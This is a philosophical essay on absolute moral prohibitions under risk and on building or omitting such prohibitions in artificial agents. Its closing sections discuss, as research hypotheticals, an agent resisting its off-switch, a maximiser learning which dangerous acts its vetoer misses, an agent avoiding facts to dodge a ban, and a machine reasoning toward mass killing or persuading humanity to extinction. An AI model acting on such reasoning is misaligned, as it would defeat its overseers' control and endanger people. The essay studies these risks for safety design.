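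Under this reply, there is no limit on the total chance of killing an innocent person. If there were seventeen skiers, you would be permitted to shoot them all, even though you would be slightly more likely than not to kill someone innocent. The reply also works only for prohibitions based on the claims of individual victims. Lazar, in *Duty And Doubt*, describes it as "intentionally very limited in scope". It would not help someone who grounds the ban on torture in the torturer's integrity, or cover idolatry, which is on Anscombe's list but has no obvious victim.

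Even when the risk to each victim is assessed separately, the problem recurs if one person faces several risks. Lee-Stronach describes a patient with three dangerous conditions, each of which needs a drug that might harm her. If each drug has a 0.04 chance of harming her, the doctor may give any one of them, but the three together have about a 0.115 chance of harming her.

Huemer's main objection is that limiting the risk to each person can favour far more destructive acts. He imagines a soldier in a just war with three ways of ending it, each of which would save many more lives than it took. The limit in this example is 10 per cent.

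| Tactic | Highest risk of wrongful death for any one person | Expected number of innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian. | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building containing 500 people, who are either all civilians or all combatants. | 10% | 50 |
| Let a computer choose one of ten cities at random, then destroy it and its million civilians. | 10% | 1,000,000 |

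The limit rules out only the first tactic, which is clearly the least bad. Huemer adds that the same thing would happen with torture, if the choice were between a 10.1 per cent chance of torturing one innocent person and the certainty of torturing a million people chosen at random from ten million. The absolutist could add a ban on acts that are certain to wrong somebody, whoever it turns out to be. That would save the cities but not the people in the building, and the absolutist would still have to explain why an act that is *almost* certain to wrong somebody is any better.

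### One choice or several

In *Moral absolutism defended*, Hawley (2008) instead keeps a limit on the total risk. As Lee-Stronach describes the rule, an agent first eliminates every option whose risk is above the limit, then chooses among the rest, perhaps by expected utility.

| Option | Chance of killing an innocent skier | People saved from the avalanches |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot neither | 0 | 0 |
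| Shoot the first | 0.04 | 10 |
| Shoot the second | 0.04 | 10 |
| Shoot both | 0.0784 | 20 |

With a limit of 0.05, the rule excludes the last option, so you should shoot one skier and spare the other. This avoids the contradiction by denying that you ought to shoot each skier whether or not you shoot the other. But ten people then die whom you could have saved by an act no riskier than the one you just performed.

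The rule also needs to say which acts belong to the same choice. If the second skier appears a week later, it seems odd that you should let his avalanche kill ten people because of a risk you took a week earlier. In Huemer's example, if past risks did count, a juror who had once convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might need to be 99 per cent sure of guilt in the next trial, while 95 per cent was enough for the juror beside him.

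Lee-Stronach objects that Hawley's rule can rule out every option. Suppose a doctor has thirty patients, and for each of them drug A has a 0.9 chance of being the right one and drug B has a 0.1 chance. Giving them all drug A has about a 0.96 chance of harming at least one patient, so even a very lax limit of 0.95 on that risk forbids it. If there is also a ban on giving anyone a drug that is much more likely to harm them than the alternative, she may not use drug B either. An absolutist could say that the doctor may always do nothing, but Lee-Stronach worries that uncertainty would then always require people to do nothing.

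Tarsney would assess each choice separately and derive the verdict on a combination from the verdicts on its parts. He thinks this fits deontology, which forbids telling one lie now even to avoid having to tell five later. On his view, you may therefore shoot both skiers. He says this holds even if a single bullet would kill both, because you still make two choices when you could have shot either skier alone. But if your only options are to kill both or neither, you make one choice with a risk of 0.0784, and you may not shoot. Whether you may kill both skiers then depends on whether you could have killed just one, which Tarsney admits is extremely counterintuitive.

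Tarsney doubts that an absolutist can do much better, and argues for this in small steps. Suppose someone may take a 0.01 risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. Presumably she may do this a thousand times in her life, with different people each time. If so, she may also do it a thousand times at once, by pressing a thousand buttons or one master button, and it should not matter if the master button is the only one she has. She is now almost certain to kill an innocent person. It can hardly be worse if she knows that exactly ten of the thousand are innocent, or if she then learns their names. But then she is knowingly killing ten innocent people to save 10,000, which an absolutist must forbid. Tarsney thinks the absolutist's least implausible option is to reject the step from a thousand separate choices to a single one.

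The limit also needs a justification, since it is hard to see why a risk of 0.27 should be acceptable and one of 0.28 forbidden. Tarsney derives a limit of 0.5 from an example about a man with tickets to a game who may have promised to help his friend paint her house that afternoon. Suppose keeping a binding promise is better than any merely enjoyable option, and breaking one is worse. If the chance that he promised is at least 0.5, painting is at least as likely as going to the game to reach any given level of goodness, and more likely to reach some levels. He then has no good reason to go to the game. Below 0.5, this argument no longer rules out going. The derivation makes the limit less arbitrary, but 0.5 is far too high for a judge deciding whether to punish someone who may be innocent. Tarsney allows absolutists to adopt stricter limits, though they would have to defend them another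 way.

### Expected value

Huemer's objection also applies to theories that rank some goods above any quantity of others. Derek Parfit suggested that no amount of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music. Suppose a donor can give $10,000 to each of two struggling artists or give the money to the poor. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly too low to justify a gift. Each gift is then a mistake, but the two together may be justified.

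Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, defend theories of this wider kind using orthodox expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. Their example is an absolutist who thinks no number of mild headaches can outweigh saving a life. Expected utility theory can accommodate this view if the total badness of headaches has an upper limit. If one death counts for 100 and any number of headaches counts for at most 10, preventing headaches can never justify a certain death, but preventing enough of them can justify a risk of death below 0.1. This threshold follows from the values given to death and headaches, so nobody has to choose it separately.

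Combined risks are still a problem for this defence. Suppose two acts each carry a 0.06 risk of killing someone, and each prevents headaches that count for 9 on their own. Each act seems justified, since its expected harm is 6 and its benefit is 9, but together the acts have an expected harm of 12 and a benefit of at most 10. Lee-Stronach acknowledges in his thesis that the defence needs a principled account of whether to evaluate single acts or sequences.

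The defence also leaves open that torture might sometimes be justified, which an absolutist about torture denies. A death that no number of headaches could outweigh might still be outweighed by two other deaths. If torture worked the same way, no amount of convenience could justify it, but preventing enough murders might.

Huemer recommends giving every reason a finite weight and multiplying that weight by the probability that the reason applies. If torturing an innocent person counts for as much as 1,000 deaths, a 0.04 chance of doing so counts for as much as 40 deaths. This handles risk smoothly but, like threshold deontology, gives up the absolute prohibition.

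Lee-Stronach argues that the problem is forbidding risky acts without considering the alternatives. Suppose a drug sometimes cures people but is so dangerous that doctors may never give it. If the only alternative is a drug that is certain to kill, this rule denies the patient his only chance of survival. Lee-Stronach concludes that absolutists should consider the agent's alternatives before judging a risky act, and argues that Kant, Anscombe and Nozick can all be read this way. This reading is doubtful for Anscombe's example of the innocent defendant, since she held that no circumstance could make it just to punish him. But an absolutist could compare alternatives when he is unsure whether an act is of a forbidden type, and rule the act out regardless of the alternatives when he knows that it is.

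### Why torture is a special case

That compromise works better for torture than for killing the innocent, because a torturer usually knows that his act is torture. An officer who gives a bound prisoner electric shocks may be unsure whether the prisoner planted a bomb or will tell the truth, but he knows he is torturing him. An absolute ban on torture therefore applies to the officer under any reasonable probability limit.

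The ban on torture would also forbid very little, even with zero tolerance for the risk of violating it, because torture is intentional. Someone who goes to the cinema may be breaking a forgotten promise, but he can't be torturing anyone by accident.

Huemer raises two problems for this kind of defence. The smaller one, which he takes from Jackson and Smith, is that people may have unconscious intentions and so can't be absolutely certain what they intend. He suggests that a ban could be limited to conscious intentions. The more serious problem concerns bans that mention innocence. A pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering might say that he did not intend to kill innocent people, since his plan would have worked just as well if everyone there had been a soldier. This is a bad excuse, but rejecting it makes the ban depend on how likely the victims are to be innocent,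 which the pilot's intentions do not settle.

A ban on torturing anyone avoids the second problem because it applies whether or not the victim is guilty, but a ban that protects only the innocent does not avoid it. In the earlier calculation about the ticking bomb, the police had a 0.2 chance of holding the wrong person, so a limit of 0.05 would forbid them to torture him. If better evidence reduced the chance to 0.04, they could torture him and then a second suspect in the same position, and the argument about the skiers would apply. An absolutist who adopts the narrower ban to escape the ticking bomb argument therefore becomes more vulnerable to the argument from risk.

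Officials who act through other people are also less certain of what they are doing. Handing a prisoner over to foreign police is not in itself torture. But if the ban on torture also covers helping others to torture, an official has to consider how likely the foreign police are to torture the prisoner, and he needs a limit on how much risk is acceptable.

### Borderline techniques

Uncertainty also arises when an interrogator knows exactly what he is doing to a prisoner but not whether it amounts to torture. He may keep a man awake for three nights without knowing how much the man suffers. He may put rats in a cell without knowing whether the prisoner has an extreme phobia of them. An army instructor may not know whether a volunteer who screams at him to stop has withdrawn his consent or is playing his part in the exercise.

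More information would not always resolve the uncertainty. An interrogator could know precisely how much a prisoner suffers and still be unsure whether the suffering is severe enough to count as torture. In a similar case from Tarsney, someone who made a promise while on a strong painkiller may know everything about the drug and still not know whether the promise binds him. Tarsney's method treats this kind of uncertainty the same way as uncertainty about the facts.

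The effect of a fourth night without sleep depends on the first three. The acts are therefore not independent, as in the case of Susan's wires and unlike that of the two skiers, so an absolutist can judge the whole series of nights without violating Huemer's principle. The skier problem returns when interrogators deprive many people of sleep. If a programme of sleep deprivation has a 0.04 chance of causing severe suffering in each of a hundred prisoners, independently, it has about a 98 per cent chance of torturing at least one and will torture four on average. An absolutist who assesses the risk to each prisoner separately, with a limit of 0.05, would allow the programme to continue.

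An official who runs such an interrogation programme has a weaker excuse than a judge who runs a court. The judge is trying to punish the guilty, so each wrongful conviction is a failure by his own standards. The interrogators are trying to make prisoners suffer enough to talk, so if someone suffers more than they expected, their plan may work better. The certainty rule would be especially dangerous here, since an interrogator could escape the ban by deliberately not finding out how much his prisoners suffer.

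This is a good reason for an absolutist to allow such techniques only when the chance that they amount to torture is very low, or to forbid them whenever there is any such chance. Police can question suspects without them, whereas courts would have to close if they could never risk a mistake. But a ban on any risk would also forbid an officer to slap a bomber, even to save a city, if there was a one-in-a-million chance that the slap would cause severe suffering. An absolutist who finds this too strict has to allow some risk and then explain what happens when officers take that risk with many prisoners.

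## Leaving such acts out when designing an artificial agent

An artificial agent is a machine or program, such as a parcel-delivery robot, that chooses actions to carry out a task. Its designers have to settle in advance how it will choose. If they give it absolute prohibitions, they must decide what it does when every option breaks one, and how large a risk of breaking one it may take. They can largely avoid both questions by instead giving it only rules that apply when certain facts hold.

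Several researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how to make such agents behave acceptably, already judge options according to the situation. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, argue that actions have a conditional form because they are based on reasons, and that this form suits instructions to a machine. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) describe moral situations as causal models and have software apply ethical principles to them. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, use a formal description of a situation and a set of principles to compute a judgement.

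### A filter for a hospital robot

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, use the example of a robot that looks after up to three patients in a hospital. Whenever it has to make a decision, it can either answer a patient's request or recharge its battery. A state of the world is a list of facts, such as the robot's position, its battery level and what the patient needs. The robot has a deontic filter, a component that removes impermissible options before the robot chooses among the rest. Given a state, the filter returns the permissible options, just as P(s) does:

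| Facts | Permissible options |
|---|---|
| The task has high priority. | {answer} |
| The task has low priority, and the robot lacks the power to do it and get back to the charger. | {recharge} |
| Anything else | {answer, recharge} |

If both options remain, the robot takes the one that serves its ordinary goals better, and picks at random if they are equally good.

A simpler design would score each result and have the robot maximise the expected total. Baum and colleagues argue against this with the case of a robot that has enough power to resuscitate a patient, but not to reach the charger afterwards. If other patients will probably need resuscitation later, recharging now may have the higher expected score. At least some ethicists would still want the robot to save the patient in front of it. Baum and colleagues add that people would not trust a robot that left the patient. Even a consequentialist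 could accept this second argument, since a loss of trust is a bad effect.

Each principle in the framework is a conditional: if certain facts hold, only certain options are permissible. Designers rank the principles, and the highest-ranking one that applies determines which options are permissible. If several principles of equal rank apply, an option has to satisfy them all. Sometimes no option does, and Baum and colleagues leave aside what the robot should do then. They advise designers who want a robot that never stops working to choose principles that cannot conflict.

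They do not leave out acts that are wrong in themselves, and they write that people want some actions forbidden in advance. A principle against torture would fit their framework, because its condition could be true in every state where torture is an option. Speith (2023), in *Building Bridges for Better Machines*, comes closer to leaving such principles out, though he does not exclude absolute prohibitions either. He says people naturally understand principles as cases where some circumstances restrict the permissible options, which is not how an absolutist understands the ban on torture.

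Designers could therefore choose this simplification within such a framework. Under it, every rule applies because of some fact that holds only in some situations, and later feedback can change any rule's rank. This excludes absolute prohibitions but not the other two claims about acts wrong in themselves. A designer who thinks that torture always has something against it, because of what it is, can still give the agent a rule against torture that other rules sometimes outrank.

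### The robot on the bridge

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) apply a filter of this kind to a robot that learns by reinforcement, trying out actions and gradually favouring those that earn the most reward. The robot has to carry a package across a river as fast as possible, and the only way over is a narrow bridge. People wander at random and sometimes fall into the water. If the robot moves onto a square of the bridge where somebody is standing, it pushes that person in. Anyone in the water drowns after a certain time unless the robot pulls them out.

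The robot has two rules, each with a fact that triggers it:

- If someone is on the bridge, wait.
- If someone is drowning, rescue them.

These are default rules, which the philosopher John Horty uses to model reasoning with reasons that can conflict. A default rule tells the robot what to do unless a higher-ranking rule defeats it. In outline, the robot works out its obligations in four steps:

1. It lists the relevant facts, including which kinds of action exclude each other in this situation.
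2. It finds every rule whose triggering fact is on the list.
3. It drops any of these rules that a higher-ranking one contradicts. If two rules conflict and neither ranks higher, it picks one at random.
4. It permits only those movements that are a first step towards doing what the remaining rules require.

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues rank rescue above waiting, with these results:

| Facts | Rules that bind the robot |
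|---|---|
| Someone is on the bridge. | wait |
| Someone is drowning. | rescue |
| Both, and the robot can do the rescue while keeping off the bridge. | wait, rescue |
| Both, and the person on the bridge blocks the way to the drowning person. | rescue |

In the last case, the robot crosses the bridge and pushes the person on it into the water. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, makes the conflict plainer by replacing "wait" with a rule against pushing people off the bridge. She writes that a robot that ranks rescue first, and so pushes one person off to save another, is "arguably" reasoning soundly, and that this makes its conduct morally justifiable. She does not claim that rescue must come first. The robot is meant to learn its rules and their ranking from a "moral judge", which could be a group of people with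 a stake in how it behaves.

Ranking rescue first in every case is hard to defend. If the robot has time to pull both people out, most people would probably want it to push past. If it has time for only one, somebody drowns either way, and the robot has put an extra person in danger for nothing. A consequentialist could object to this ranking as much as an absolutist could. Neither rule depends on how much time there is or how many people are drowning, so the obvious fix is to make the rules depend on more facts.

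More facts would not settle every case. Suppose five people are drowning on the far side, one person is blocking the bridge, and the robot can save the five only by pushing that person in and leaving him to drown. Even with a full description of the situation, the designers still have to decide whether the robot pushes him.

### Adding "never push a person"

Suppose the designers add the rule "never push a person", with no triggering fact. The rule represents an absolute prohibition here, though probably no absolutist would defend it as it stands, since it would forbid pushing someone out of the way of a falling tree. Many absolutists forbid only intended harm, and they could treat the harm from the robot's push on the bridge as a foreseen side effect. The robot does not use the person as a means, since it would reach the others more easily if the bridge were empty.

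In Horty's logic every default rule needs a premise, so a rule that always applies needs one that is always true, such as "either it is raining or it is not", which follows from any list of facts. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues take their premises from labels attached to each state of the world, so in their version the designers would have to add the same label to every state. Both methods are easy to program.

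The premise by itself changes very little. The robot can push someone off the bridge only if someone is on it, so Dargasz's rule against pushing already applies in every situation where the new rule could matter. What changes the verdict is the new rule's rank. Here are the results when the only way to the drowning people is through the person on the bridge:

| Rank of "never push a person" | What the robot does |
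|---|---|
| Below rescue | It pushes the person in and goes to the rescue. |
| Neither above nor below rescue | It picks one of the two rules at random. |
| Above rescue | It does not push, and the others may drown. |

The middle row follows from step 3. If designers added the rule but forgot to rank it, the robot would obey its supposedly absolute prohibition only some of the time, about half if it picks with equal chances.

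To make the prohibition absolute, the designers have to rank it above every rule the robot has now and every rule it might learn. They also have to stop feedback from changing that rank. Normally, if the moral judge told the robot that it should have pushed one person to save five, the robot would learn to rank rescue higher. Alternatively, the designers could put "the robot does not push anyone" among the background facts. The robot would then treat a rescue that requires a push as impossible, like going north and south at once. No rule could defeat the prohibition, but one of the robot's facts would really be an instruction.

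Giving a principle a low rank can also do more damage than one might expect. Suppose the bridge is wide enough for the robot to go round the person on it with only a slight delay, and the designers rank "rescue" above "do not push". In the 2019 framework, only the highest-ranking principle that applies has any effect, so "do not push" would have none, even though the robot could go round.

| Option | Does "rescue" permit it? | Does "do not push" permit it? |
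|---|---|---|
| Go round | yes | yes |
| Push past | yes | no |
| Wait | no | yes |

"Rescue" permits both going round and pushing past, so the filter returns both options. The robot then takes the faster one and pushes someone into a river to save a few seconds. Speith describes a "hard" filter that avoids this by applying lower-ranking principles as long as some option remains. Here it would leave only "go round". Horty's default rules give the same result, because the two rules do not conflict when there is a way round. So designers who leave out absolute prohibitions still need a method that applies a lower-ranking rule whenever the robot can obey it.

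An absolute prohibition also has to be worded so that it applies to the agent's own options. Speith remarks in a footnote that there is an obligation at all times that no one is tortured, which he gives as an example of an obligation about how the world should be rather than about which option to choose. An agent with only the first kind of obligation might torture one person to prevent five other acts of torture.

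### What designers gain

One advantage of the simplification is that the robot can explain each obligation by pointing to a fact. If asked why it abandoned a delivery, it can answer that a person was drowning. Baum and colleagues designed their framework partly to produce such explanations, because they think people cannot reasonably trust a machine whose decisions nobody can explain. In their version for uncertain situations, the robot builds an argument for each possible case from the facts of the case, the principle that applies and the options that principle permits. The moral judge's corrections similarly include both what the robot should have done and why.

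This advantage is smaller than it looks. When the person on the bridge blocks the way, both triggering facts are present and neither explains why the robot pushes. It pushes because it ranks rescue higher, and that ranking came from somebody's earlier feedback, not from anything in the situation. A robot with an absolute prohibition can also explain itself. It can answer, "It would have meant pushing someone into the river," which anyone can understand, and an absolutist would say that this answer needs no further support.

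Being able to revise the rules is also useful. In one of Dargasz's examples, a robot has not yet learned that a drowning person is a reason to stop, so it carries on with its delivery. The moral judge tells it what it overlooked, and it adds the missing rule. Designers who fix a prohibition permanently can't correct it this way, so they would have to accept mistakes like the one about the falling tree or reprogram the robot. But a judge who is careless, or who cares mainly about fast deliveries, could use the same feedback to teach the robot that pushing people is acceptable.

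Finite weights are easier to handle when the robot is unsure of the facts. To deal with this uncertainty, Baum and colleagues calculate a moral force for each option. They multiply the probability of each possible case by the importance of the principle that applies in it, then add up the results for all the principles that permit the option. They add this moral force to the option's expected usefulness for the robot's ordinary task, and the robot chooses the option with the highest total. In their example, an option with a moral force of 18 and a usefulness of 3 beats one with 10 of each, by 21 to 20. An absolute prohibition does not fit into such a sum. They note that a designer might have to give a principle infinite weight to make sure the robot always follows it, which brings back the problems of tiny risks and of situations where nothing is permissible.

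In the same sum, the second option would win by 22 to 21 if its usefulness were 12, even though the moral reasons for it are much weaker. That may be tolerable when a robot is choosing which patient to visit, but if one of the options were torture, a sufficiently useful result could outweigh any finite objection. Baum and colleagues admit that this method gives no strong guarantees, and that nobody could verify that a care robot would always attempt a rescue when there was even the slightest hope. For lethal autonomous weapons and other dangerous systems, they think the filter should override usefulness completely, even if the system sometimes stops working as a result.

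Designers who build an agent that is able to torture also determine whether it treats torture as absolutely prohibited, even if they don't say whether absolutism is right. Dargasz points out that there is no widely accepted ethical theory to build into a machine, and Speith deliberately leaves the choice of principles to developers. Leaving that choice open is reasonable for a general framework, but it does not work for a finished agent of this kind. Speith mentions the case of torturing a person to find a nuclear bomb, as an objection to deontological theories that still holds when a machine follows them. In that case, a machine with an absolute prohibition would let millions of people die, while one without it might torture the prisoner, depending on how its other rules rank.

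### When the omission is harmless

Leaving out a prohibition makes no difference if the agent can never perform the act. The hospital robot, for example, can never torture anyone. Speith lists the tasks that patients can request from it: tidying up, fetching water, fetching a person, giving medicine and resuscitation. The robot might recharge while a patient is waiting for medicine and leave him in pain, but this would not be torture, because his pain has no role in its plan.

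The simulated rescue vehicle in *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) is another harmless case. It can only move, pick up victims and set them down, and its user tells it to rescue a particular victim. Some versions have a norm against driving through fire, flooding and other hazards. The "deontic" version gives up its next action only if another available action leads to a state that is better by this norm. Otherwise it drives into the hazard. This is sensible, since driving through a flood to reach somebody isn't wrong in itself.

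A norm of that kind would not work as an absolute prohibition on torture. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues define the norm as a preference for avoiding hazards when states are otherwise equivalent. In the ticking bomb case the states are not otherwise equivalent, because the city survives if somebody tortures the bomber and is destroyed if nobody does. A norm against torture with the same structure would therefore have no effect in the case where absolutists most need it.

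The omission stops being harmless once an agent's abilities are broad enough. If designers later gave the hospital robot arms strong enough to hold a patient down, they would have to reconsider its rules, even though its list of tasks might stay the same. The more general an agent's abilities are, the harder it is to be sure that no combination of them amounts to torture. Designers of such an agent could still leave out the prohibition if they reject absolutism, but they should do so for that reason and not to simplify the program.

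### Torture is not a basic movement

An agent has to examine its situation even to follow an unconditional prohibition. The robot on the bridge has six basic actions: moving in any of four directions, staying where it is, and pulling someone out of the water. Moving south counts as a push only if somebody is standing on the next square of the bridge. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues therefore define a kind of action, such as a rescue, as the set of sequences of basic actions that would carry it out in the current state. They assume that the robot already has the information it needs about these sequences for every state, and leave having the robot learn it to future work.

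That assumption is much harder to satisfy for torture. A program that controls a prison's lights and loudspeakers might have no operation called "torture", but it could keep a prisoner awake for a week by switching on lights and playing noise. To obey a prohibition on torture, it would need to know how long he has been awake, how badly he is suffering, whether he has consented and why the noise is being played. A guard who wants to make the prisoner talk could tell the program that he is testing the loudspeakers.

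Checking one step at a time makes this worse, just as an interrogator who considers each hour separately might never find any torture. The filter for the bridge permits a movement if it is the first step of some sequence that meets the robot's obligations. In the prison, switching on a light is the first step of many sequences that are not torture, so a filter of this kind would permit it every time unless its description of the current state included the previous nights.

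Even an unconditional prohibition on torture requires a program to check the facts that determine whether an act is torture, such as how long a prisoner has been kept awake. The program can ignore how many lives are at stake, because that doesn't affect whether the act is prohibited.

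## Building absolute prohibitions into artificial agents

Designers can have reasons to give an agent absolute prohibitions even if they aren't absolutists. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) recommends such bans for the sake of safety and sets aside whether any act really is absolutely prohibited. Designers may not know what goals training has given an advanced agent, but they can limit the damage if the agent will never use certain means, whatever its goals. Like a rule-consequentialist's ban on torture, these bans are justified by how often exceptions would go wrong, so they do not need the ground claim.

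### Barrington's safety reasons

Suppose an agent concludes that it should kill millions of innocent people. Either people would want it to do this, or its goals are wrong. Say that beforehand there was a one in a million chance that people would want it and a one in a thousand chance that the agent's goals were wrong in this way. Once the agent has reached its conclusion, it is about a thousand times more likely that its goals are wrong than that people want the killing. Barrington infers that a ban on mass killing would improve the agent's behaviour. McMahan and Fried could accept this argument equally easily. It works only if people would almost never want the act, so it supports a ban on mass killing much better than a ban on lying. Whether it supports a ban on torture depends on how many real cases resemble the ticking bomb.

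An agent with good values might also do something terrible. Suppose the resources that keep a hundred people happy could instead support a million beings of some other kind, each ten times happier. An agent that maximises welfare would have a reason to replace the people. Its designers could train it to believe that humans are worth more than any number of these beings, but Barrington thinks this false belief would cause trouble. The agent might find evidence against it, or explain it by supposing that human DNA is what matters, and then fill the world with unconscious creatures that have human DNA. With an absolute ban, the agent could keep its accurate beliefs and still not replace anyone.

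Reinforcement learning creates another problem because agents learn by trying actions, and some actions should not be tried even once. Training in a simulation helps, but no simulation matches the world exactly, and an agent that keeps learning after its release also keeps experimenting. Barrington thinks a ban on extremely harmful acts would have little downside here, since such acts are hardly ever the best choice.

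Finally, designers need to be able to switch an agent off. An agent that only maximises expected value may have a reason to stop them, since it will achieve less once it is off. Some researchers have tried to balance an agent's rewards so exactly that it is indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch, but this is very hard. Barrington would instead forbid the agent to interfere with the switch and require it to shut down when someone presses it, even if it would prefer to stay on. But a requirement to shut down is an absolute duty to act, so it can conflict with a ban on killing. If someone presses the switch while the agent is flying an aircraft, the agent may have no option that satisfies both.

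Barrington admits that the wording of a ban matters a great deal. An agent forbidden to kill people could, for example, make them so miserable that they kill themselves.

### Barrington's decision model

Barrington gives every possible result of an act two scores. Its deontic weight measures how far the agent keeps its duties, and its value measures how good the result is. The agent then chooses in four steps:

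1. It calculates the expected deontic weight of each option in the same way as an expected value.
2. It rounds this weight to the nearest multiple of some number n, which can vary with the context.
3. It keeps only the options with the highest rounded weight.
4. Among these, it chooses the option with the highest expected value.

Suppose that killing one person has a deontic weight of −1 and that n is 0.1. A program that drives an ambulance has three options:

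| Option | Chance of killing a pedestrian | Expected deontic weight | Rounded | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the road to clear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Drive carefully | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0 | 60 |
| Drive along the pavement | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 90 |

When the program drives carefully, the small risk of killing someone rounds to zero, so the program may take that risk for the patient's sake. But no expected value, however high, would make it drive along the pavement while the risk of another option rounds to zero.

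The model rounds the expected weight of a violation rather than its probability, so it can distinguish between risks that a simple limit on probability would treat alike. A one-in-a-million chance of killing one person has an expected weight of −0.000001, which rounds to zero. The same chance of killing a billion people has an expected weight of −1,000.

The model also ranks options when all of them are dangerous, so it is a version of lexical priority and not a filter. If one option has a 0.31 chance of killing someone and another has a 0.32 chance but would cure billions of headaches, both round to −0.3 and the agent cures the headaches. If the chances were 0.349 and 0.351, they would round to −0.3 and −0.4, and the headaches would not affect the choice. Barrington accepts this because an absolutist has to draw a line somewhere.

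Small risks still add up. When each of the two skiers has a 0.04 chance of being innocent, shooting one rounds to zero but shooting both rounds to −0.1. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk, so that it can't commit a forbidden act in small steps. The agent's past then affects what it may do, as it does under Hawley's rule if past risks count. This is harder with software because a company can run thousands of copies of one agent, and the designers would have to decide whether one copy's risks count against the others.

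Barrington uses an example to show that such an agent does not maximise expected value. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and there is a 0.01 chance that the chamber he would fire is loaded.

| Choice | The chamber is loaded (0.01) | The chamber is empty (0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the trigger | Ronnie kills Amber. | Amber gets a small fright. |
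| Do not pull it | Many other people die. | Nothing happens. |

If Ronnie knew that the chamber was loaded, he would have to refrain, because saving any number of lives could not justify a killing that was certain. If he knew that it was empty, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. But he doesn't know, and if a 0.01 risk rounds to zero, he ought to pull the trigger when enough lives depend on it. This violates the sure-thing principle, which says that if you ought to do something if a claim is true, and also if it is false, you ought to do it even when you don't know which.

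Some decision theorists argue that anyone who violates such principles will sometimes choose an option certain to leave them worse off by their own standards. Barrington replies that results are not the only standard an absolutist uses. That is a fair answer to the charge of irrationality, but Ronnie's case raises a more practical worry. If he could open the revolver and look, he would refrain whatever he saw, leaving a 0.01 chance that many people die. By the model's own scores, he does better not to look. An artificial agent built this way could have a reason to avoid finding out whether its act is forbidden, like an interrogator who prefers not to know how much his prisoners suffer. Its designers would need a further rule against such avoidance.

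Barrington describes two ways to train such an agent. One is to penalise it for taking unacceptable risks even when they turn out well. If a painkiller cures headaches but kills half the patients who take it, the agent is penalised for prescribing it even when the patient recovers. The other is to train two programs, a maximiser that proposes actions to earn reward and a vetoer that blocks those that are too risky. Barrington argues that the maximiser would learn to stop proposing acts that the vetoer blocks, so experience would not turn the whole system back into a maximiser of expected value. But the maximiser would presumably also learn which dangerous acts the vetoer fails to block, since those would still earn it reward.

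### Deontological agents that may not be safe

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an agent with good deontological principles might still be unsafe without extra bans. He counts an agent as morally aligned if a plausible set of moral rules largely guides its behaviour, and as safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people, especially by causing human extinction. When moral alignment and safety conflict, he would put safety first, because extinction is irreversible and nobody could be certain that the agent's moral rules were correct or that it was applying them properly.

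His main target is moderate deontology, on which the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them, though not infinitely stronger. D’Alessandro derives a surprising conclusion from this:

1. Having a child creates a person who will experience both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. Harm is permissible only if the benefits are dramatically greater.
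4. The benefits of an ordinary life to the person who lives it are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. Therefore, it is wrong to have children.

If harms count ten times as much as benefits, a life with 50 units of pleasure and 10 of pain contains 50 units of good and the equivalent of 100 units of bad. The philosopher David Benatar reached a similar conclusion by arguing that most lives are very bad, but this version doesn't need that premise. D'Alessandro also discusses an argument by Mogensen and MacAskill that deontologists should do as little as possible. Almost any act slightly changes when some children are conceived, and therefore which people exist, so the agent helps to cause everything those people suffer. Someone who does nothing merely allows suffering, which many deontologists think is less serious than causing it. D'Alessandro accepts Unruh's reply that causing harm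 is no worse than allowing it if the act doesn't raise anyone's risk of suffering. Most people would in any case treat such conclusions as evidence against the theory, but D'Alessandro worries that a machine might act on them.

A machine that thought it wrong to create people could refuse to help, or switch itself off. D'Alessandro describes two possibilities that are more dangerous. The machine might expect people to use it later to create vast numbers of new beings, perhaps by settling other galaxies. If it aimed to commit as few wrongs as possible over its existence, it might kill or disable some 10¹⁰ people now to avoid helping to create 10²³ later. Or it might want other agents to follow its principles too, and persuade humanity to die out voluntarily. A persuasive enough machine would need to convince only a small group of leaders.

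The machine's reasoning for the mass killing is like that of a man who will murder five people tomorrow unless he murders one today. A prohibition on the machine's present act would block this reasoning. To build this prohibition into Barrington's model, designers would have to leave the agent's own later violations out of the deontic weight. Persuasion is harder to rule out. D'Alessandro thinks any deontologist would allow rational persuasion, and that it is hard to say where that ends and manipulation begins.

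D'Alessandro makes a similar case against contractualism, which judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Many contractualists think it wrong to harm someone seriously without consent, and nobody can consent to being born. People would object to a principle that required extinction, but a machine certain of its own principles might dismiss their objections as unreasonable. He also cites Finneron-Burns, who found no obvious contractualist objection to voluntary extinction.

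The danger is more direct if a machine follows John Taurek, who denied that harms to different people add up. On this view, a million deaths are no worse than one. Some of Taurek's followers would toss a fair coin to decide whether to save a smaller or a larger group, and others would weight the coin by the size of each group. A machine that used the weighted coin to choose between human extinction and the death of half of humanity would choose extinction one time in three. Another version requires the machine to save the larger group when the harms are of the same kind, but D'Alessandro objects that it gives no way to compare deaths with other things the machine might value.

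He is less critical of libertarian deontology, which is based on self-ownership, because creating a child does not obviously use the child. But some libertarians oppose procreation for that reason, and it is unclear how far the theory would let anyone restrict a hobbyist who makes deadly viruses in his garage.

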